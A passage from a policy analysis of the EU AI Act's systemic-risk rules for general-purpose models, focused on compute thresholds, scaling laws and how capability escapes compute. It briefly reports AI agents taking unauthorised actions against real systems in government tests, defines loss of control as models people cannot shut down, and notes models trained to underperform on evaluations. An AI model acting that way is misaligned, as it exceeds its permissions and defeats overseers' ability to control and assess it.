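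Article 51 appears to let wide reach make up for modest capabilities, since it allows the Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission also says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. If such capabilities are always necessary, as Hacker and colleagues believe, a mediocre model can never qualify, no matter how many people use it. They regard this as a defect and want lawmakers to drop the restriction to the most advanced models.

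*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the Commission could use reach as one criterion among several. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because counting indirect contact would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

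Röttger and colleagues propose that any company offering a model to many users report each month how many of them sent it more than a certain number of requests. For websites that don't require registration, the company would count internet addresses instead. A developer who connects an app to the model would count as one user, even if the app had a million users, so the company behind the app would report those separately. The Commission would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues leave the threshold open but expect it to be in the millions. They reject public figures such as download counts because these measure a model's popularity but not how many people in the Union use it.

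The risks they have in mind are mostly biases. Suppose a modest model has 300 million users, a tenth of them ask it about an election, and a slight slant in its answers changes the vote of one in every thousand who ask. The slant would change 30,000 votes, although no single conversation would look alarming. With 500 users, it would almost certainly change none.

If the model with 500 users were the most capable in the world and could find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, one malicious user could be enough to cause a disaster. The code of practice calls this "asymmetric impact". A small user base reduces the danger because fewer people might misuse the model, especially if the provider checks who its customers are. But it does not protect against thieves who copy the parameters, or against harmful actions that the model takes on its provider's own computers.

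Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but they consider it almost certain that harms from reach are already occurring, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are. A near-certain harm can justify precautions even if it is moderate, so a widely used model may deserve at least as much scrutiny as one that might cause a catastrophe, provided the scrutiny would prevent the harm. Attempts to extract dangerous knowledge from a model and measures to protect its parameters do little to reduce political slant. Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties in the draft code they examined are general enough to include tests for bias.

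Reach is therefore a good reason to require some duties, such as bias tests and monitoring, but not to impose the whole upper tier. The Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, already has a rule based on reach. As Hacker and colleagues explain, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their effects on fundamental rights, elections and public health, whether or not their technology is advanced. However, the law does not cover a language model unless a platform or search engine uses it. A reach criterion in the AI Act could fill this gap, but it would mean more work for providers and for the AI Office, which has few staff.

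### The four risks in the Code of Practice

Providers that sign the code have to assess four risks for every systemic-risk model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* describes them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
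- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in software.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Critics object that the list is too narrow. Hacker and colleagues point out that the code names fundamental rights as one of five general types of risk, alongside public health, safety, public security and society as a whole, but hardly mentions rights in the four specified risks. Large-scale discrimination, false information and environmental damage are missing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) had earlier used a broader list, asking 76 experts about disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and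 bias, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts judged many of the 27 proposed countermeasures to be effective and technically feasible across all these areas, which suggests that a broader list could be manageable.

One reply is that the four risks are a minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The code gives many examples, from major accidents to discrimination and loss of privacy. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because providers may not treat these risks as seriously as the four they must always assess.

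A better reply is that the list follows from the definition. According to Röttger and colleagues, the drafters deliberately concentrated on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether discrimination gets worse in more advanced models is mixed, but still conclude that it qualifies because people use those models so widely. Other rules may be better suited to harms that do not depend on advanced capabilities. For example, small image models can produce fake nude pictures of real people. In July 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that are made for this purpose or lack reasonable safeguards against it, however advanced the underlying model is. No comparable rule covers false statements by an ordinary chatbot, so the complaint that the list is too narrow still has force in that case.

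The opposite criticism is that the four risks are too speculative, and that providers should focus on harms already affecting people. This was a source of tension while the code was being negotiated. The law does not require a past disaster, since reasonably foreseeable effects are enough, and waiting for proof is a bad approach when harms may be irreversible. The risks are also not purely theoretical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that during capability tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people nineteen times in ten test runs.

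That is far from a model that nobody can shut down, and loss of control remains the hardest of the four risks to estimate. The code calls for providers to investigate it without assuming that it is likely. A provider that finds no realistic way for its model to escape control can document that result and the tests that support it.

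## Training compute: how it is counted and why it predicts capability

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but nobody can make that comparison before a model exists. The argument's second premise therefore uses training compute as a substitute. The strongest case for this premise is that training compute predicts how much a model learns, the developer knows the figure in advance, and no developer can simply decide to build the same model with less compute.

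### Scaling laws

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. For each token, they take the probability the model gave to the token that came next and calculate the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values over a long text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

When developers increase the parameters and the training text together, the loss falls along a predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Its simplest form is:

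*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, and *a* and *b* are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs of known size. The formula is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. More detailed versions add a constant for the part of language that no model could predict.

Early studies of language models put *b* at roughly 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.0, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5%. At 10^25 FLOP the loss would be 1.78 and the probability about 17%, and at 10^26 FLOP the loss would be 1.59 and the probability about 20%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

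The easy gains come first, so these gains look small for the money even though the model is learning harder things. Once it knows grammar and common phrases, it can improve its predictions only by learning harder skills, such as working out the answer to a calculation before the text gives it.

Developers rely on scaling laws when they plan. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers trained several small models on different mixtures of data and used the results to predict a large model's performance on each. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a comparison of 231 language models from different developers, in which larger training runs clearly tend to have lower losses.

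The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 32 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, and four times that used to train Google's PaLM, published in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM.

### From better prediction to better performance

Nobody uses a language model for its low loss. The premise also requires that better prediction leads to better performance on tasks, and here the evidence is weaker. The clearest support comes from models that one developer has trained in similar ways at different sizes. Meta's three Llama 3.1 models are an example (the compute figures for the two smaller ones are estimates, based on about 15 trillion training tokens):

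| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.0% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48.3% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 51.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% |

Every score rises with compute, but the second increase in compute raises scores much less than the first. This is partly because Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones after their main training.

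*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) shows a similar pattern for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 models. As training compute rises from 3.0 × 10^22 to 4.7 × 10^23 and then 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the average score on seven tests rises from 62 to 75 and then 78. But in the same table, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored only 72, although it took about twice as much compute as the OLMo-2 model that scored 75. Compute is a better guide to capability within a family of models than between developers, whose data and methods differ, but the Act has to compare models from different developers.

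Compute also predicts overall performance better than performance on any one task. Erben and colleagues call even the correlation with scores averaged over many tasks weak, though still useful for forecasting, and they do not consider compute a reliable predictor for individual tasks. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, although on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling.

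Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. This can happen when a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, because steady improvement on each step then looks like a sudden jump in the final score. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem 3% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%.

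A regulator can therefore use compute to sort models into broad classes, but not to predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. The Act's presumption requires only the sorting, because it concerns whether a model is among the most advanced.

### Two ways to count

The usual method, behind most of the European Commission's estimates for small models, starts from the model's design:

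training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026) calls this the standard approximation and uses it to compare more than a dozen open models.

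Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. To estimate their training compute, we count only the active parameters, those used to process a given token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the results of other calculations.

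The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both were possible. The Joint Research Centre study recommends that providers report both and that the regulator use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The European Commission lets providers use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be slightly above the threshold even if the estimate was acceptable. Errors of this size make no difference for a model at several times the threshold.

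### Two worked cases

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Meta's own figure and is almost four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra computation needed to process long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25.

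The hardware figures are consistent with this. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the usual two to four months for a large training run.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model published in December 2024, is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

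6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is a third of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of chip time for the main training run, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Dividing the number of operations by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. If an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, utilisation was about 34%. But DeepSeek did much of the training in a less precise number format, in which such chips run about twice as fast. Against that higher peak, utilisation would be 17%.

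The two models also fit the second premise poorly. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the Llama model's compute, yet it scored about the same on MMLU (88.5%) and better on GPQA (59.1%). Such efficiency gains are the main reason a leading model can fall below a fixed compute threshold.

### What "cumulative" includes

The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, which covers more than the main run. The European Commission says that, as a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning counts, for example, because it changes the parameters.

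Compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. This can add a lot to the total. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because prediction needs only two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer keeps one trillion of those tokens and trains a model of the same size on them, the training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third as much.

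Erben and colleagues would instead count a computation if it directly updates the model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They would not count the generation of synthetic text that could train any model, arguing that the text's origin is hard to trace and that a company that makes such text should not be worse off than one that obtains it elsewhere. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

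Their second criterion is designed for cases like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count that left out the games would miss more than 99% of the compute. The criterion is also relevant to language models, because developers now use similar methods to train them to reason.

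Both approaches leave out experiments and discarded runs that produced only knowledge for the developers. The Commission also excludes safety tests and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns.

When a model is made by merging earlier ones, the Commission counts the compute used to produce all the parameters that go into it. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, but for a mixture of experts assembled from existing models, they would count only the largest component. If a developer built one from ten separately trained models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total would be 2 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule, above the threshold, and 2 × 10^24 under theirs, well below it. They admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute, but they saw no evidence that anyone was doing so.

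Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that scaling laws describe that phase and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute. That figure is dated, since Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later training. But a broader count does not solve the underlying problem, because later training can improve a model out of all proportion to the compute it uses. For example, training Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers took the Allen Institute for AI about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute already used to train the model, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

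### When a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider

If the original provider keeps training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. Another firm that trains the model further generally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The threshold is a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute.

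For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another five trillion tokens. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion. A firm whose modification met it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and have to notify the Commission.

If a firm modifies a systemic-risk model and neither knows nor can estimate how much compute was used to train the original, it becomes a provider when its modification uses more than a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, this is only about a quarter of the limit that would apply if the firm knew the original training compute. Meta published that figure, but if a developer keeps its figure secret, customers who modify its model could become providers after using much less compute.

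A firm can also take an existing model over the threshold by training it further. Adding 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training to DeepSeek-V3 would bring its cumulative compute to just over 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to train the existing parameters counts too.

### Why compute rather than another measure

Heim and Koessler call training compute the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. Besides its link with capability, they mainly cite its practical advantages. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, so the two works are not independent endorsements.

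One advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. Training a leading model ties up thousands of chips for months, so companies plan it carefully. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer usually has a rough idea of the compute one to three months before training and a reliable estimate in the last two weeks. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Benchmark scores are available only after the model exists, and the number of users only after its release.

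Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can train or instruct a model to do badly on a test without making it less capable in other situations, whereas reducing training compute makes the model worse unless the developer also finds a more efficient method. Heim and Koessler regard such discoveries as normal progress rather than evasion, but they still allow an equally capable model to fall below the threshold.

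Training compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model's design. It also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold exempts small developers.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the link between compute and danger is weak. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If the correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each quantity depended directly only on the one before, the correlation between compute and capability would be 0.72, and between compute and risk only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter, and that tests of the model itself should determine which safeguards it needs.

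This supports the second premise, which is only about capability. It also fits the Act, under which exceeding the threshold mainly obliges the provider to investigate and manage the risks. For that purpose, compute only has to be a better measure of danger than the alternatives available before a model is released, and so far it is.

### What a large budget shows

A training run at the threshold is no longer very expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. DeepSeek's main training run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which suggests a higher cost of about $16 million at the threshold. Neither estimate includes staff or earlier experiments.

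Erben and colleagues cite research finding that each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute as the year before. If that trend has continued, a training run at the threshold costs roughly $3 million to $8 million in late 2026.

The largest runs cost far more, but their developers rarely publish the figures, so the cost has to be roughly estimated from the hardware. In July 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Using all of them for 100 days would cost $480 million at $2 per chip-hour and, at 40% utilisation, would provide 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, 34 times the threshold. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, much faster than chips became cheaper, so the most expensive runs of 2026 probably cost more than $480 million.

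A large training budget is some evidence of capability, because a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model unless smaller experiments have gone well. But the budget adds little to the compute figure, since the cost of a run is essentially the number of operations multiplied by their price. It is also not separate evidence of risk, because an expensive model can turn out badly or have no dangerous skills.

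Training spending is better evidence of who can afford to comply. A company that spends $480 million on one training run can also pay for thorough testing, which is a reason to place the burden of proof on it. This argument is much weaker for an organisation that has spent $5 million, and it weakens every year as the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls.

### Checking declared figures

Outsiders can verify training compute in principle, but regulators depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical way to check whether a reported figure is accurate or whether a company has disclosed all its large training runs.

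The simplest check is to request the documents behind both counting methods and compare the results. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though this would also flag honest developers who train efficiently.

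Hours of chip time alone give only a rough estimate of training compute, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. Suppose a regulator knew that the main run took 2.664 million chip-hours and that each chip could perform up to 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the less precise format, but did not know the utilisation. Assuming the usual 20% to 60%, it would estimate between 3.8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Even the lower estimate is above the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens.

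Cloud companies could provide independent evidence of training compute. Their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates this method as ready for use. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise the training. Billing records help little when a developer owns its data centres or spreads a run across several suppliers. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would often need help from other governments.

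The Commission currently has a reasonable chance of catching a provider that declares a tenth of its real compute, but it would struggle to catch one that underreports by 20% to stay below the threshold. Meters built into the chips could eventually make this smaller underreporting detectable, though Ansari cites an estimate that they would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

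## Where capability comes apart from training compute

Training compute predicts capability well only while developers train their models in similar ways, and their methods keep changing. Developers find techniques that need less computation, train small models on the output of large ones, add new kinds of training after the first phase, and let finished models work longer on each answer. All four can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests, which weakens the second premise.

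### The same performance for less compute

When a developer removes junk from the training text or improves a model's design, the next model can reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency and express it as a factor, so a method that needs a third of the compute is three times as efficient. They can rarely afford to train large models with both old and new methods to measure the gain, so they usually infer it from published models.

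Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra compute when the method stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the method. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate is fragile, because the Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of four and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of twenty. The full range runs from 1, meaning no gain at all, to 50.

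Several other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found a 7.5-fold gain across the field between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year.

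Two estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. That guess includes post-training, which most estimates capture poorly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

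Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. If each rate had held for three years, matching that model in late 2026 would take:

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Compute needed in late 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2.3 × 10^23 |
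| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10^19 |

At a sixfold gain, the matching model would take less training compute than even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough test for general-purpose models. The last row is hard to believe, because a single H100 chip at 40% utilisation could do that row's computation in about 32 hours, and nobody trains the equal of a leading 2023 model on one chip in that time. A rate that holds for the cheapest models over a short period evidently does not compound for years.

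Epoch AI has similar doubts about its own tenfold figure, since it would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The essay also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Three- to sixfold a year seems a sensible working assumption. At that rate, a model trained now with between 5 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

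Defenders of thresholds can reply that efficiency gains may favour whoever has the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. According to Epoch AI's description of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues, new methods will widen the lead of the largest developers, and training compute will still rank models roughly by capability.

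However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 88% figure depends on extrapolating their results to runs 100,000 times larger. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), judged this kind of scale-dependent progress negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scale but suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building larger and larger models. If chips were scarce, they might look for different methods.

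### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher has written, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information. After "The capital of France is", the student learns from them that "Paris" is right and also that "Lyon" is a far better guess than "banana".

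DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to Epoch AI. Both models were small by present standards and did not generate text. Erben and colleagues cite a study that used high-quality synthetic data to train small text-generating models in school mathematics. A model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% on a standard test, using compute equal to about 2% of its original training. One with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. These gains are on one kind of problem, though, and small models still seem less able to reason across different subjects.

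The Commission's rule for counting a student model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but generally includes the compute the teacher uses to write text for the student. If the teacher supplies probabilities instead, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to calculate them.

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on all of them, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The student's total is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so the presumption does not apply, although the abilities the student gains from the teacher took more than ten times the threshold to create.

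The usual answer is that somebody has to build the teacher first, and if its developer puts it on the market, the teacher exceeds the threshold and the upper-tier duties apply to it. The student is also normally weaker than its teacher, so distillation usually produces models that trail the best ones. This answer fails if the developer keeps the teacher for internal research and sells only the student. The Act does not cover such a teacher, so the student could be one of the best models on the market without any model in the chain falling under the presumption. The Commission would then have to notice the student's performance and designate it.

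### Training after the first phase

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training algorithm makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

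The effect is large enough that a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of about what the leading models gain in a year. Every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

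DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 comes closer to showing that the threshold itself can fail. Its training, including that of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that when R1 appeared in January 2025, it matched the best closed model of 130 days earlier. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about nine times the compute, was 71 days behind the best closed model at its release.

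Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, concludes from developments like these that reasoning models undermine compute-based law in general, not only the threshold in Article 51. As long as progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could see who was buying the chips and roughly forecast what each run would produce. He doubts that progress can keep coming from larger runs, partly because the supply of text is limited. The world has about 300 trillion tokens of text by one estimate, and leading models were already trained on around 15 trillion. If developers turn to other methods, more companies may reach the frontier in ways that are harder for regulators to see, and the threshold will miss the real source of their models' capabilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" very broadly.

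Caputo also expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The AI Office cannot test every general-purpose model, so it needs some number to help it choose which ones to examine.

The Commission's broad counting rule, which came out after his essay, does much of this stretching and should cover the practice attempts in reinforcement learning. As developers use more compute for such training, the declared totals will rise. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably not use less training compute than GPT-4.5. On this view, the reversal was a temporary effect of a new method that still used little compute. But a simple total treats every operation alike, and later training can add far more capability per operation, as it did for Tülu 405B.

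### Letting the model work longer

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer. A reasoning model can use more of it by writing out more reasoning before it answers, and any model can use more by making many attempts, from which a person or program picks the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so training compute stays the same.

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported that the same model scored higher when its answers were chosen from more attempts. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

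It is less certain how much training compute this can replace. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons at greater length. These figures are illustrative, not measured. A model with 40 billion parameters and about 10^24 FLOP of training uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, so 1,000 attempts of that length use 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The training compute saved, almost 10^26 FLOP, would be enough to answer about 120 million questions this way.

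Training the larger model therefore makes sense for a company that answers billions of questions, but someone with a single very hard problem would do better to rent chips for the smaller one. Many of the feared misuses are of this second kind. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and they help most where success is easy to recognise. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in one attempt out of a hundred, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce one, and the attacker can see which attempt succeeded. Someone trying to make a pathogen has no comparable way to check a thousand different sets of instructions.

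Ansari finds that none of the threshold regimes in his survey addresses inference. The survey covers only three: the AI Act, a revoked American executive order, and a British code without statutory force. The finding still holds for the AI Act's presumption, which counts nothing that happens after training. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, but no amount of inference compute obliges a provider to notify the Commission.

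The defence of training compute as a guide to capability is that strong models also improve when they work longer. If extra inference compute improves the best and the mediocre models alike, their ranking stays the same. Erben and colleagues also observe that later techniques seem to need sufficient first-phase training. Both points are reasonable, but they assume that everyone spends about the same on inference. A well-funded user of a second-tier model can outspend the ordinary user of a leading one, and a model's training record does not show how much its users spend.

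### Hooker's critique, two years on

Sara Hooker's 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, brings together many of these objections. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that builds language models and so has a commercial interest in the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. It accepts that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, where what is measured relates clearly and directly to harm. Low birth weight, for example, is a good warning sign for an infant's health. Hooker argues that training compute has no such relation to risk, because the inferences from compute to capability and from capability to risk are both weak. Data quality, later training and new designs affect capability independently of compute, and risk also depends on factors such as the contents of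 the training data, the safeguards, and the setting in which people use the model.

Some of her evidence was weaker than it looked. Cohere's summary notes that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with over twenty times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so the small model took about a fifth of the compute. Both models were far below 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison shows rapid progress in efficiency but does not test the threshold.

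She expected that methods other than larger training runs would increasingly determine performance, and that models below a threshold would outperform models above it. Both expectations have held up well. The reasoning models show the first, and DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled Llama 3.1 405B within five months, is a clear case of the second. She also warned in the summary that regulators would scrutinise models above the threshold that were no riskier than those below it. Erben and colleagues, who defend compute thresholds, concede that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP already captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

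According to the summary, dated July 2024, it was also unlikely that any existing model met the current thresholds, so regulators might overlook present risks. The claim about existing models failed that same month, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the European threshold. The prediction that developers would game thresholds instead of reducing risk is still unproven.

Hooker's critique is most persuasive about the step from capability to risk, which counting compute more accurately cannot fix. She was also right that the relation between compute and capability is loose and changes over time, but that does not mean it is too loose to identify the leading models.

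### How fast open-weight models catch up

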